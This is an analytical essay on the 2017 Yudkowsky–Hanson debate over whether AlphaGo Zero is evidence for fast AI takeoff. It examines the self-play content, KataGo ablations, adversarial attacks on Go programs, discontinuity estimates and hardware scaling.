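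Yudkowsky's historical examples are striking but selected. In 1901, two years before he helped achieve powered flight, Wilbur Wright thought it was fifty years off. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky conceded that other people had said "fifty years" and been right. He also cited a survey by Grace and colleagues, which gives a better reason to doubt such forecasts. Machine learning researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. When the question was about automating every occupation, the figure was 121 years. Estimates this sensitive to wording could hardly show the effect of a single result in Go.

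Some readers did say they had changed their views on when AI would arrive. One wrote that the essay had raised their probability of an early arrival from very low to plausible. Another had expected computers to master Go shortly before the end, and became far more worried when they did. A third still thought AI was probably further away than Yudkowsky did. None of this concerned how fast AI would improve after reaching human level.

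### The exchange of 18 to 22 October

*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) announced the program on 18 October and presented it as part of a long-standing ambition to create algorithms that reach superhuman performance in the hardest domains with no human input. Yudkowsky posted his reaction on Facebook almost at once, and Hanson replied there. Hanson later dated the post to 17 October, presumably by mistake, since that was the day before the announcement.

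Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want), published *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* on 19 October. He saw the program as a small working example of an alignment strategy he had already proposed. A developer starts with a weak system, calls it many times to reach a better judgement than it could in one step, and trains it to produce that judgement directly. In AlphaGo Zero, the network is the weak system and tree search improves on its judgement. Christiano hoped to replace tree search with a method that lets a system think longer while keeping its aims intact. He warned that tree search in pursuit of a simple goal in the real world would not keep them intact.

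Christiano reported no change of view about takeoff speed or timing. He thought his strategy might solve much of the problem if powerful AI systems happened to resemble AlphaGo Zero. Yudkowsky borrowed Christiano's term "capability amplification" to describe the training loop, but Christiano had not offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence for a foom.

MIRI published Yudkowsky's essay on 20 October, and he posted it on LessWrong the next day. He argued that AlphaGo Zero looked more like the world he had described in 2008 than the one Hanson had described. A simple design had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. DeepMind had got far ahead without relying on a market of specialised components. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. Yudkowsky called this "an element of evidence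 that favors the Yudkowskian position over the Hansonian position", and presented Hanson's views as he remembered and understood them.

The phrase indicates a direction but not an amount. The LessWrong copy of the MIRI essay adds a summary line with a much stronger claim, that the situation "looks nothing like the Hansonian hypothesis". Quoting only one of these gives a misleading idea of how confident Yudkowsky was.

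Yudkowsky reported changing his own mind. He wrote that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its gains, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did" on the spectrum between him and Hanson. He therefore updated towards faster gains than he had argued for, but gave no probability before or after the update. He also said that most of his 2008 argument had been about self-improvement, and that something resembling a foom had now happened in Go without it. He granted that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI and that Go is a closed system that suits self-play. If Hanson's side now meant to rely on the real world being much harder to learn about than Go, he wanted them to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it. The essay does not estimate when AGI will arrive.

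Hanson answered on LessWrong on 22 October, noting that Yudkowsky had reposted the Facebook text without Hanson's replies. As in 2008, he accepted that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's but doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world. He regarded AlphaGo Zero as one more simple general tool, like linear regression. He thought that broad abilities would take complicated combinations of many such tools, so finding one more could not be much evidence either way. He also repeated his estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress. He did not report changing his mind on either question, though he acknowledged that neither his view nor Yudkowsky's could easily be proved wrong.

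### The comment threads

The first objection under Hanson's reply was that he had listed ways the evidence might not apply and ended up treating weak evidence as no evidence. Hanson answered that he did count the evidence, as the difference between having N simple general tools and having N+1. By analogy, he argued, a large terrorist attack is some evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent, but each day without one is slight evidence that they are becoming rarer, so the whole record may leave the estimate unchanged.

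Suppose one view leads people to expect a powerful general tool every five years on average, and a rival view leads them to expect one every ten. A discovery is twice as likely under the first view, so it doubles the odds in that view's favour. Each year without a discovery multiplies the odds by e^(−0.1), or about 0.9, so seven such years halve them. A discovery after a seven-year wait therefore leaves the odds where they began, as Hanson said. Three discoveries in five years would multiply the odds by 2³ × e^(−0.5), or nearly five.

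One commenter regarded AlphaGo Zero as a third or fourth data point, after neural networks' successes in image recognition and Atari games, and was starting to see a pattern. Hanson could reply that these successes all came from the same tool and should count as one data point. But a single tool that succeeds at such different tasks is more general than most of the tools on his list, which also supports Yudkowsky's position.

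Another reader had never seen Hanson's position change since 2008, and so thought that his not changing it this time carried no new information. That is partly fair, but a person who had seen no strong evidence against their position in nine years wouldn't have changed it either. A reader who leaned towards Hanson said their view would shift if scientists came to agree that the brain is simple and uniform, or if long-run data showed AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex.

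In the thread under Yudkowsky's essay, only one reader, Peter McCluskey, reported changing his view on a crux of the 2008 debate. Over two years he had become substantially more confident in Hanson's explanation of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. The change came from Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, which attributes the human advantage to social learning, and not from AlphaGo Zero. According to McCluskey's summary, three-year-old children do slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most parts of tests resembling IQ tests and outperform them only in social learning. Chimpanzees mature faster than children, so a comparison at that age may favour the chimpanzees, but the book is still directly relevant to Yudkowsky's main evidence about architecture.

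Other readers tried to measure how efficiently AlphaGo Zero had learned. One estimated that 120 million people had played Go throughout history, at about 44,000 games each, or about 5 trillion games in total. AlphaGo Zero surpassed all of them after about 5 million games, so it seemed a million times more efficient than human civilisation. Two others objected that the number of games means little, because strong players also learn by solving problems and analysing positions. The comparison also reverses for an individual professional, whose 44,000 lifetime games are about a hundredth of what AlphaGo Zero played.

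Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer and former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, was impressed and scared in some ways, and in others found the result "cool but not scary". He reported no change in his views on takeoff. He noted that Go suits the method well, and wondered whether a program trained this way could play poker, where players hide their cards, without being exploited. He wrote that the method should work on chess with almost no changes, and that he would not be shocked if the resulting program crushed the best chess programs.

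A commenter called gjm disagreed, expecting ordinary programs such as Stockfish to search so much faster on equal hardware that a neural network would not be worth the extra computation. AlphaZero tested this within seven weeks, and Mowshowitz was right that the method would carry over. But gjm still objected that the hardware was unequal, estimating that AlphaZero's chips did about 5,000 times as many operations per second as Stockfish's processors. That is about twelve doublings, and at 20 Elo points per doubling, the same power might have given Stockfish another 240 points, enough to explain the result. The estimate treats a TPU operation as equal to an ordinary processor instruction, although Stockfish could not have used TPUs.

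The thread resumed in 2020, when Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, wrote that much of the essay also applied to OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. A year later he judged that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of everyone else's models.

### The missing predictions about Go

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky described asking a panel of AI experts for the least impressive achievement they were very confident would not happen within two years. Most of them had just agreed that AGI was far off. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other named a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, a test that requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored between 50 and 60 percent, and within months researchers had reached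 about 70. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who understands AI well enough to rule things out for ten years should be able to rule something out for two.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson meets that standard on Go. In the 2017 exchange, neither cited a correct forecast of his own from before AlphaGo, and Yudkowsky lost the one bet he mentioned. His comments during the Lee Sedol match did not hold up well either. After the second game, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that AlphaGo played games that looked even to human experts and won them in the end. When AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added a note saying that the loss had at least partly invalidated the post, and that it might take several years to find out what truly superhuman Go looked like. Ten months later, AlphaGo Master won its 60 games against top professionals.

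In Hanson's favour, he had already argued in 2016 that large gains in narrow software are normal, so he did not invent that argument to explain away AlphaGo Zero. But because he expected such gains in any narrow product, hardly any result in Go could have counted against his view.

An event can surprise both sides of a debate and still favour the side that gave it the higher probability, so Yudkowsky's failure to predict AlphaGo does not by itself refute his claim about the evidence. If his 2008 view had given such fast progress a 10 percent chance and Hanson's had given it 2 percent, the event would multiply the odds on Yudkowsky's view by five. If Hanson's view had given it 8 percent, the factor would be only 1.25. Nobody wrote down such numbers beforehand, and each man interpreted the result only after seeing it. Placing them on a single spectrum also obscures that they disagreed about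 several things. The Go result might show that design matters more than either had thought without showing that one project can outgrow the world.

Years later, Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, had given AlphaGo a 20 percent chance of beating Lee Sedol, and that he had not disagreed. A reader checked and found that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open had shown 65 percent on the day before the first game, and that Metaculus, another forecasting site, had shown 64 percent. Unless Yudkowsky had some other forecast in mind, AlphaGo's victory was less of a surprise than he remembered. He also told Christiano repeatedly that AlphaGo should have surprised someone with Christiano's views. Christiano found this frustrating, and because neither of them could point to an earlier statement of what those views implied about Go, they had little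 evidence to settle the disagreement.

The positions people reported in 2017 were as follows.

| Author | Observation relied on | Crux addressed | Reported update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | AlphaGo Zero surpassed human Go knowledge without using it, after two years of very fast progress | Architecture or content, locality, speed of gains | Towards faster gains than he had argued for in 2008, size not given; nothing on arrival |
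| Hanson | Broad software combines many tools in complex ways | Architecture or content in broad systems, locality | None on takeoff or arrival |
| Christiano | The network learns to imitate the results of its own search | None in the debate; his subject was alignment | None on takeoff or arrival |
| Mowshowitz (comments) | Go has fixed rules, complete information and a clear winner | How widely the method applies | None on takeoff or arrival |
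| McCluskey (comment) | Young children outperform chimpanzees only in social learning | Why humans surpassed chimpanzees | Substantially towards Hanson over two years, because of Henrich's book |

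## Does discarding human Go knowledge count against accumulated content?

In the essay that MIRI published, Yudkowsky recalled having said that "human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap", and thought that AlphaGo Zero had borne this out. His argument has six steps:

1. People built up knowledge of Go over centuries, including tactics and standard corner sequences.
2. AlphaGo Zero used none of it.
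3. AlphaGo Zero nevertheless played better than people, and better than programs that had learned from people.
4. So in Go, a good architecture can replace the content that people have accumulated.
5. What holds for Go also holds for many other domains.
6. So the need for accumulated content will not prevent an AI from gaining ability quickly in many domains at once.

The main dispute is over step 5. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson, accumulated knowledge was the barrier to fast gains across many domains at once, and a single board game cannot show that other domains lack such a barrier. Step 4 follows easily if "content" means what people have collected, but in the debate it covers everything a system has learned, and AlphaGo Zero had learned a great deal by the end of its training.

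### The content that self-play produced

Only the parameters of AlphaGo Zero's network changed during its forty-day run, so everything it gained from its games was content. Hanson's side can therefore argue that content mattered as much as ever but did not have to come from people.

Yudkowsky has a good answer to this reply. Content matters for takeoff speed if a newcomer needs it and has trouble getting it, and AlphaGo Zero made its own within days. Someone who makes the reply can keep a claim about what skill consists of, but must give up the claim that content slows a newcomer down in Go.

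Some of the self-made content matched what people already knew. Researchers have studied this most closely in chess. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked inside the network for more than a hundred concepts that chess players and programmers use, such as forks, mobility and king safety. For each layer, and at many stages of training, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a concept's value from the layer's 16,384 outputs. They scored most of these formulas on new positions by

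r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean).

A perfect formula scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. Formulas for Stockfish 8's overall evaluation of a position scored above 0.75 after ten layers once the network had trained for 64,000 of its million steps. Many concepts began to emerge around step 32,000. Early in training, AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning depended mainly on material (the pieces each side had left), and king safety and mobility became important only later. A second training run gave very similar results. The team could not find a few concepts, mostly ones about pawns, but their method favours formulas that use few outputs and may have missed information spread across the board.

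AlphaGo Zero's network agreed with professionals on about half of their moves, which is hard to reconcile with the remark that our accumulated skills are crap. When they disagreed, the professional's move was not necessarily a mistake, because several moves may be about equally good.

These studies show that one can read a concept from a network, but not that the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues say that they measured correlation. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), a study of language models that play Go, cites a program for the board game Hex as a warning. The program's network encoded information about strategically irrelevant parts of the board, yet it still played there.

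Other parts of AlphaZero's content were new to people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted chess concepts that go beyond human play and taught them to four grandmasters. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes these concepts as alien but learnable. Four players are a small sample, but the result suggests people can learn some of the knowledge a program gains through training, so it need not stay with the project that produced it.

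This content could consist of a few deep principles or a mass of detail. Yudkowsky's emphasis on insight suggests principles, while Hanson expected detail. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer (the type of network used in language models) that plays chess at grandmaster level without search. Its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85 percent accuracy and its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 percent, which they interpreted as a drift towards alien representations. McGrath and colleagues had seen a similar drop for some concepts in AlphaZero. They gave the simpler explanation that the later layers may no longer use the information, or may store it in a form that a linear formula cannot read.

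*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* reports that the transformer's rating falls from 2,750 in ordinary chess towards amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting order of the pieces behind the pawns. This result is more telling, because the rating should have fallen much less if the transformer's skill consisted mainly of general principles. AlphaZero might cope better with Chess960 because it can search.

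Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tried to put such knowledge into words by having language models write short rules that are true or false of a chess position, such as "the player to move is ahead in material". They tested whether the rules could distinguish positions that follow Stockfish's best move from positions that follow a weaker one. Anthropic's model Fable 5 scored 3.1 percent when it simply proposed rules. It scored 29.6 percent, the best of eight models, when it first built a set of rules by testing them on 200,000 positions. Choosing the best rule for each position with hindsight, from all eight models' selections, gave 66 percent. The method also found useful concepts in Go. A single yes-or-no rule is limited in what it can express, so people could probably explain more of Stockfish's skill than these scores suggest. Even so, the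 results fit Hanson's picture of many details better than a picture of a few principles.

### How much DeepMind built in

The psychologist Gary Marcus challenged step 2. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, rejected DeepMind's claim that the program had started as a blank slate. He described the abilities of any mind or machine as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e).

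Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be minimal. AlphaGo Zero started with tree search, convolutional layers, the rules and the board's symmetries. Marcus added that most of the paper's seventeen authors knew Go well, including Fan Hui, the European champion.

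Marcus compared AlphaGo Zero with an earlier DeepMind program that learned Atari video games from the screen and the score, without built-in rules or tree search. He concluded that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to built-in structure that the Atari program lacked. AlphaGo Zero's rating fell by 2,130 points when it played without search, which supports his conclusion. Marcus also suspected that DeepMind had tried the Atari program on Go and had not reported the failure. He had no evidence for this, but his main conclusion does not depend on it.

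Marcus's objection is strong against the phrase "blank slate" but weak against Yudkowsky's argument. His main examples, tree search and convolution, are architecture in the sense used in the debate, so they show how much good design can do.

Marcus's other argument gives more support to Hanson's position. He expected different tasks to need different built-in machinery: tree search for board games, operations on sentence structure for language, geometry for three-dimensional scenes, and an understanding of other minds for problems involving alliances. The poker program DeepStack had already needed different structures from AlphaGo Zero's. If Marcus is right, broad ability requires accumulating many specialised designs.

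Later programs partly support Marcus's predictions. He predicted that a system for both Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's programs. In 2020, DeepMind published MuZero, which played both kinds of game by planning with a model it had learned. It relied less on built-in rules than AlphaZero but kept the tree search. Marcus also wrote that he would be astonished if a version without convolution, or something similar, learned as well in comparable time. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes a Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network and learned entirely from its own games. It trained more slowly and was weaker for the same amount of search, as Marcus would have expected. With a lot of search, it still won two of three games against professionals, so strong play was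 possible without convolution.

### What human Go knowledge is still worth

David Wu's open-source program KataGo makes it possible to estimate how much training some human Go knowledge saves. Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo starts from random play and uses no human games. Wu reported in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) that KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. KataGo used about 1.4 GPU-years of computing, roughly a fiftieth of ELF's 74.

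To find out where the savings came from, Wu ran ablations, which are training runs that each leave out one component. Each lasted about two days.

| Component left out | Type | Elo rating | Training time to reach that rating, relative to the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1,329 | 1.00 |
| Mixing quick and full searches | general | 1,242 | 1.37 |
| Forced exploration, with its traces removed from the training data | general | 1,276 | 1.25 |
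| Layers that summarise the whole board | general | 1,153 | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | general | 1,255 | 1.30 |
| Predicting the score and who will own each point | Go-specific | 1,139 | 1.65 |
| Handcrafted Go features and rules about passing | Go-specific | 1,168 | 1.55 |

Mixing quick and full searches works because the network learns two things that need different data. Each game gives only one result for learning to predict the winner, so it helps to finish many games quickly. Learning to choose moves requires careful searches. KataGo therefore searched fully on a quarter of its turns, trained only on those turns, and played the rest fast.

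The four general improvements multiply to a factor of about 3.6 and the two Go-specific ones to about 2.6, for a combined factor of 9.1. That leaves much of the fiftyfold saving unexplained. Wu suspected that the short runs understated the techniques' benefits and that engineering differences accounted for some of the remainder.

Only the last row of the table clearly involves the kind of human Go knowledge that Yudkowsky meant. Its handcrafted features include some that the first AlphaGo also received, such as whether a ladder works. Predicting who will own each point requires little Go knowledge beyond the scoring rule, and it helps because it identifies which part of the board the network misjudged. Without the handcrafted features and the rules for passing, training took 55 percent longer. A project with 55 percent more computing power could do without them, so this knowledge is useful,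 but lacking it is not much of a barrier. Wu did not test whether human game records would have saved more.

KataGo also bears on how general the method is. Marcus had pointed out that AlphaGo Zero might have to restart training to play on a board of a different size. Wu varied the board size and rules while training KataGo, and a single network learned to handle them all. But improvements that are general in principle may still need adjusting for each game. According to *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), the best way to divide computing between finishing more games and searching positions more carefully may differ between Go and chess.

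Yudkowsky had suggested that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, it would be because of Google's chips, DeepMind's expertise, or both. Within about two years, Facebook, the volunteer project Leela Zero, and Wu, who worked at a trading firm, had all built strong programs of this type. This is evidence against DeepMind having a lasting advantage in Go, though all three could use its published method.

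### What self-play missed

AlphaGo Zero's successors play far better than people in ordinary games, but they can badly misjudge positions that amateurs handle easily. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs called adversaries solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo. An adversary could query KataGo's network about any position, and its tree search used the answers to predict KataGo's replies. It trained only on its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.

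The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent as much computing power as KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. These wins are weak evidence about KataGo's understanding of Go, and banning early passes stopped the attack.

The second adversary exploited a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, known as a cyclic group, and then captured it. It won 95.7 percent of games against a version with the passing ban when KataGo ran 4,096 search simulations per move. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Against the version without the ban, the adversary still won 72 percent of games when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move. The adversary loses to amateurs, but human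 experts learned its method and used it to consistently beat several superhuman programs. Wang and colleagues also cite Timbers and colleagues, whose attack beat a replica of AlphaZero in 65 percent of games at 800 simulations per move.

KataGo's developer responded by starting at most a few tenths of a percent of self-play games from handwritten positions that contained such rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two of their own. The first had nine rounds, in each of which KataGo trained against an adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The second used the vision transformer to check whether convolution had caused the weakness.

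| Defence | Attack | Simulations per move by the defender | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten positions, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Handwritten positions, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

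Training against an attack worked well for that attack, but new adversaries found variations, most of which used a ring of a slightly different shape. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. The attacks also took little computing. The newly trained adversary in the table used less than 5 percent as much as the program it beat. More search did help the program in that case, cutting the adversary's win rate to 4 percent at 4,096 simulations.

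The vision transformer had the same weakness, so convolution is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues thought self-play was a likely cause, since a program that always plays an opponent like itself is rarely pushed to explore unfamiliar strategies. If so, the source of a program's content does matter, even when the content is good enough to beat every human in normal play.

Human game records might not have fixed the problem, because such rings are probably rare in human games too. People's advantage is that a novice can learn to defend from a short explanation, while KataGo trained on many examples and still failed when the shape changed slightly. This weakens step 4 of Yudkowsky's argument as well as step 5, because the architecture matched or exceeded human knowledge in most positions but did not replace all of it.

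### Closed systems and what remains of the content thesis

Yudkowsky replied to the objection that Go is a closed system by arguing that people also had all the information they needed, yet took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. He argued that to expect slow progress elsewhere, Hanson's side would have to assume both that the world is full of facts that even a very fast mind would find hard to discover and that an AI could not quickly learn those facts from people, even though people learn them from each other.

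The first assumption is quite plausible. AlphaGo Zero could calculate the result of a move, but someone testing a drug has to wait to see what happens to the patients. If each of the 4.9 million games in the three-day run had been a one-hour experiment, running them one after another would have taken about 560 years. A faster mind might need far fewer experiments, but Go provides no evidence of how many fewer. The second assumption is much weaker, because an AI that could learn from human records would not need to repeat all the work behind them. But that AI would be using accumulated human content, which AlphaGo Zero did without, so AlphaGo Zero is not evidence of how well this would work. Language models later provided more direct evidence by learning from human text.

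An AI can surpass people at Go and chess without starting from their accumulated knowledge of the game. This doesn't refute the claim that a capable system needs a large amount of detailed content, because AlphaGo Zero had to produce such content before it could play well. In fields without an accurate simulator that takes little compute to run, that content still has to come from people or from observing the world, and how much this slows an AI down depends on how quickly it can learn from those sources.

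## How abrupt the progress in Go was, and how much of it was computing power

Yudkowsky also based his argument on speed. In the essay MIRI published, he wrote that Go programs took two years to go from not coming close to beating a professional to far surpassing every human. He said this happened without any self-improvement, and attributed it to "what happens when you improve and simplify the architecture".

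The dates are roughly right, but the argument also depends on how strong Go programs already were in 2015, and on whether the progress came from better design or from a much larger budget for computers.

### Hours, years and decades

Three processes ran at very different speeds, and they are easy to confuse.

| Process | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run of AlphaGo Zero | random play | stronger than AlphaGo Lee | 36 hours |
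| DeepMind's research | win over Fan Hui, October 2015 | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 2 years |
| Computer Go as a field | better than human beginners, by 1987 | better than the best human, 2017 | 30 years or more |

AlphaGo Zero's three days of training are the length of one program's training run, which depends heavily on how many machines DeepMind ran at once. They do not measure the pace of AI research, although the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017) mentions them alongside "the feverish rate of progress in modern AI". The length of a training run matters for takeoff in one way, because it is the delay between a finished design and a strong system. With AlphaGo Zero, a rival would have had only days to react. But people took years to find the design, and the training run did not improve it.

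The dates for the whole field come from Katja Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), a study for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. The first Go program dates from 1968, but the evidence on early programs' strength is poor because they seldom played in human tournaments. Grace used a cautious argument to date superhuman play to 2017. AlphaGo won a three-game match in May 2017 against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, but three games cannot prove that it was the better player. The October version beat the May version 89–11, so it would be better than Ke Jie if the May version could win more than 11 percent of its games against him, which is a safe assumption.

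The two years Yudkowsky cited are the longest a foom could last under the most generous definition he had accepted, and Go programs did go from modest to overwhelming ability in that time. But human engineers made every change between one version and the next, so the two years measure how fast DeepMind's strong and well-funded research team worked.

### Go programs against people

Go players rise through the kyu grades, from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, and then through the amateur dan grades, from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals have their own dan grades, from 1 to 9. The weaker player in a game can start with extra stones on the board, called a handicap. Handicap games make it possible to measure the strength of a program that would lose every even game to a professional.

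computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* puts such games on one scale. It treats one handicap stone as worth one amateur grade, professional 1-dan as amateur 6⅓ dan, and professional 9-dan as amateur 9 dan. A handicap of n stones counts as n − ½ grades. A program that beats a 9-dan professional with four stones therefore plays at about 9 − 3½ = 5½ dan. The table applies this scale to some of the best-known games.

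| Date | Program | Result | Strength on this scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1997 | Handtalk | won two of three games against trainee professionals, with 11 stones | about 6 kyu |
| March 2012 | Zen | beat Masaki Takemiya, 9-dan, with five stones and with four | about 5½ dan |
| 2013 | Crazy Stone | beat Yoshio Ishida, 9-dan, with four stones | about 5½ dan |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | beat Fan Hui, 2-dan, 5–0 in even games | at least 6⅔ dan |
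| March 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | beat Lee Sedol, 9-dan, 4–1 in even games | at least 9 dan |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo | beat Ke Jie, 9-dan, in even games | above 9 dan |

Progress before AlphaGo was uneven. The Go programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto writes in *Trends and Observations in Computer Go* that the field moved "at a snail's pace" until 2006, when the best programs were about as strong as an average amateur. Then programmers discovered Monte Carlo tree search. According to computer-go.info, faster processors had done little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006 because the programs had no good way to use them. Monte Carlo tree search could spread its simulations over many processors, so more hardware again improved play. Late in 2014, programmers began to add convolutional networks.

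Yudkowsky was right that no program had beaten a professional in an even game on the full board before October 2015, but programs had arguably come close. Since 2012, programs given a four-stone handicap had been beating famous professionals, which puts them only about one grade below Fan Hui. AlphaGo also did not hopelessly outclass Fan Hui, who lost all five formal games but won two of five informal ones played with less time per move. Miles Brundage noted in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that many press accounts left out those two wins.

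Other Go programs were also improving quickly. Brundage, a researcher on AI policy and forecasting, pointed out that DeepMind's published comparison left out the newest rivals. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan on the KGS server in January 2016, reportedly because it had started to use neural networks. Facebook's darkfmcts3, built by one or two people, rose two or three grades in a few months to a solid 5 dan on the same server.

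Progress was most abrupt after the match with Fan Hui. Within five months, AlphaGo had climbed at least another 2⅓ grades and beaten Lee Sedol.

### Was AlphaGo a discontinuity?

In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020), AI Impacts measured the size of a jump by how early it came:

years of discontinuity = (new level − level the trend predicted) / progress per year on the earlier trend.

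If a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, the trend would predict 610 today. If the measure is actually 800, the jump is (800 − 610) / 2 = 95 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of more than 100 years large.

The researchers examined 38 technological trends, chosen mostly because they looked likely to contain jumps, and found ten events that had clearly produced a large one. Nuclear weapons were some 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. The ratings of the best chess programs never jumped even ten years ahead of trend between 1984 and 2018. Neither did the accuracy of image recognition in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won a major competition, although there were only two earlier years to compare it with. The published case studies do not include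 Go.

The handicap record gives a rough estimate of how far AlphaGo was ahead of the trend. Programs rose from 6 kyu at the end of 1997 to 5½ dan in 2013, which is 10½ grades in about 15 years, or 0.7 a year. At that rate, they would have reached 5½ + 3 × 0.7 = 7.6 dan by March 2016. If AlphaGo was then exactly as strong as Lee Sedol, at 9 dan, it was (9 − 7.6) / 0.7 = 2 years ahead of the trend. It was probably stronger, and each additional stone of strength adds about 1.4 years. To count as even a moderate discontinuity, it would have had to be more than five stones stronger than Lee Sedol. It lost one of its five games to him, so it was not that much stronger.

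This calculation rests on a handful of games and assumes that a handicap stone is worth the same at every level. The result also depends heavily on the choice of trend. Programs made no visible progress against professionals between 2012 and 2013, and Brundage also reported a slowdown before the last burst of improvement. The 2016 jump looks huge compared with a trend based only on 2012 to 2013, but very small compared with one based on the faster growth after 2006. AlphaGo Zero may have been further ahead of the trend than AlphaGo Lee, but it can't be placed reliably on the scale without games against people.

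Forecasts made before the event support the same conclusion. In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and predicted superhuman play within four years, which Brundage counted as one year off. Early in 2015, Michael Bowling, who had led work on an almost perfect poker program, told Brundage it would take five years at most. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, expected it to take ten. Yudkowsky, citing DeepMind's paper, wrote in January 2016 that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend, but that figure fits the more pessimistic guesses and not the extrapolations. Brundage himself estimated that AlphaGo came perhaps a few years early, and less than that after allowing for the extra effort, data and hardware. This seems about right for the victory over Lee Sedol.

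### What the hardware contributed

The programs in the record ran on very different machines. At one event in November 2014 they played on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs against Fan Hui. A chart of the leading programs therefore reflects both progress in Go programming and increased spending on computing power for a match.

Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* attributed the win to familiar algorithms, superb engineering and "fairly standard hardware", listed as 48 processors and 8 GPUs. That was the hardware for the single-machine version, not the one that beat Fan Hui. Brundage drew the opposite lesson from DeepMind's own figures, in which the company's hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. With 48 processors and a single GPU, AlphaGo rated about 2,200, only slightly above Crazy Stone and the standard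 version of Zen, and possibly no better than the newest Zen.

These figures can be used to estimate how much more hardware a gain in playing strength requires. A 22-fold increase in hardware is log₂ 22, or about 4.5, doublings.

| Increase in GPUs | Elo rating | Doublings | Elo points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | about 2,200 to 2,890 | 3 | about 230 |
| 8 to 176 | 2,890 to 3,144 | 4.5 | about 57 |

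Returns from adding hardware were falling steeply. The number of ordinary processors also rose in the second case, from 48 to 1,202, so the GPUs alone do not account for even the 57 points.

Shortly before the match with Lee Sedol, Brundage made a forecast from the relationship between GPUs and Elo. The figures came from games at 2 seconds per move, but AlphaGo would have about 5 minutes per move against Lee, which is 150 times as long, or 7.2 doublings. Even at 57 points per doubling, the extra time would add about 410 points and bring AlphaGo to roughly 3,550, compared with the 3,500 or so that Brundage assumed for Lee. The extra time alone might therefore have been enough to match Lee, though DeepMind also improved the algorithms.

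By the same arithmetic, at 57 points per doubling, going from 3,144 to AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 would take about 36 doublings, or tens of billions of times as much hardware. AlphaGo Zero played on four TPUs. Hardware for play therefore explains much of the advance up to October 2015, but almost none of the advance over the two years that Yudkowsky emphasised.

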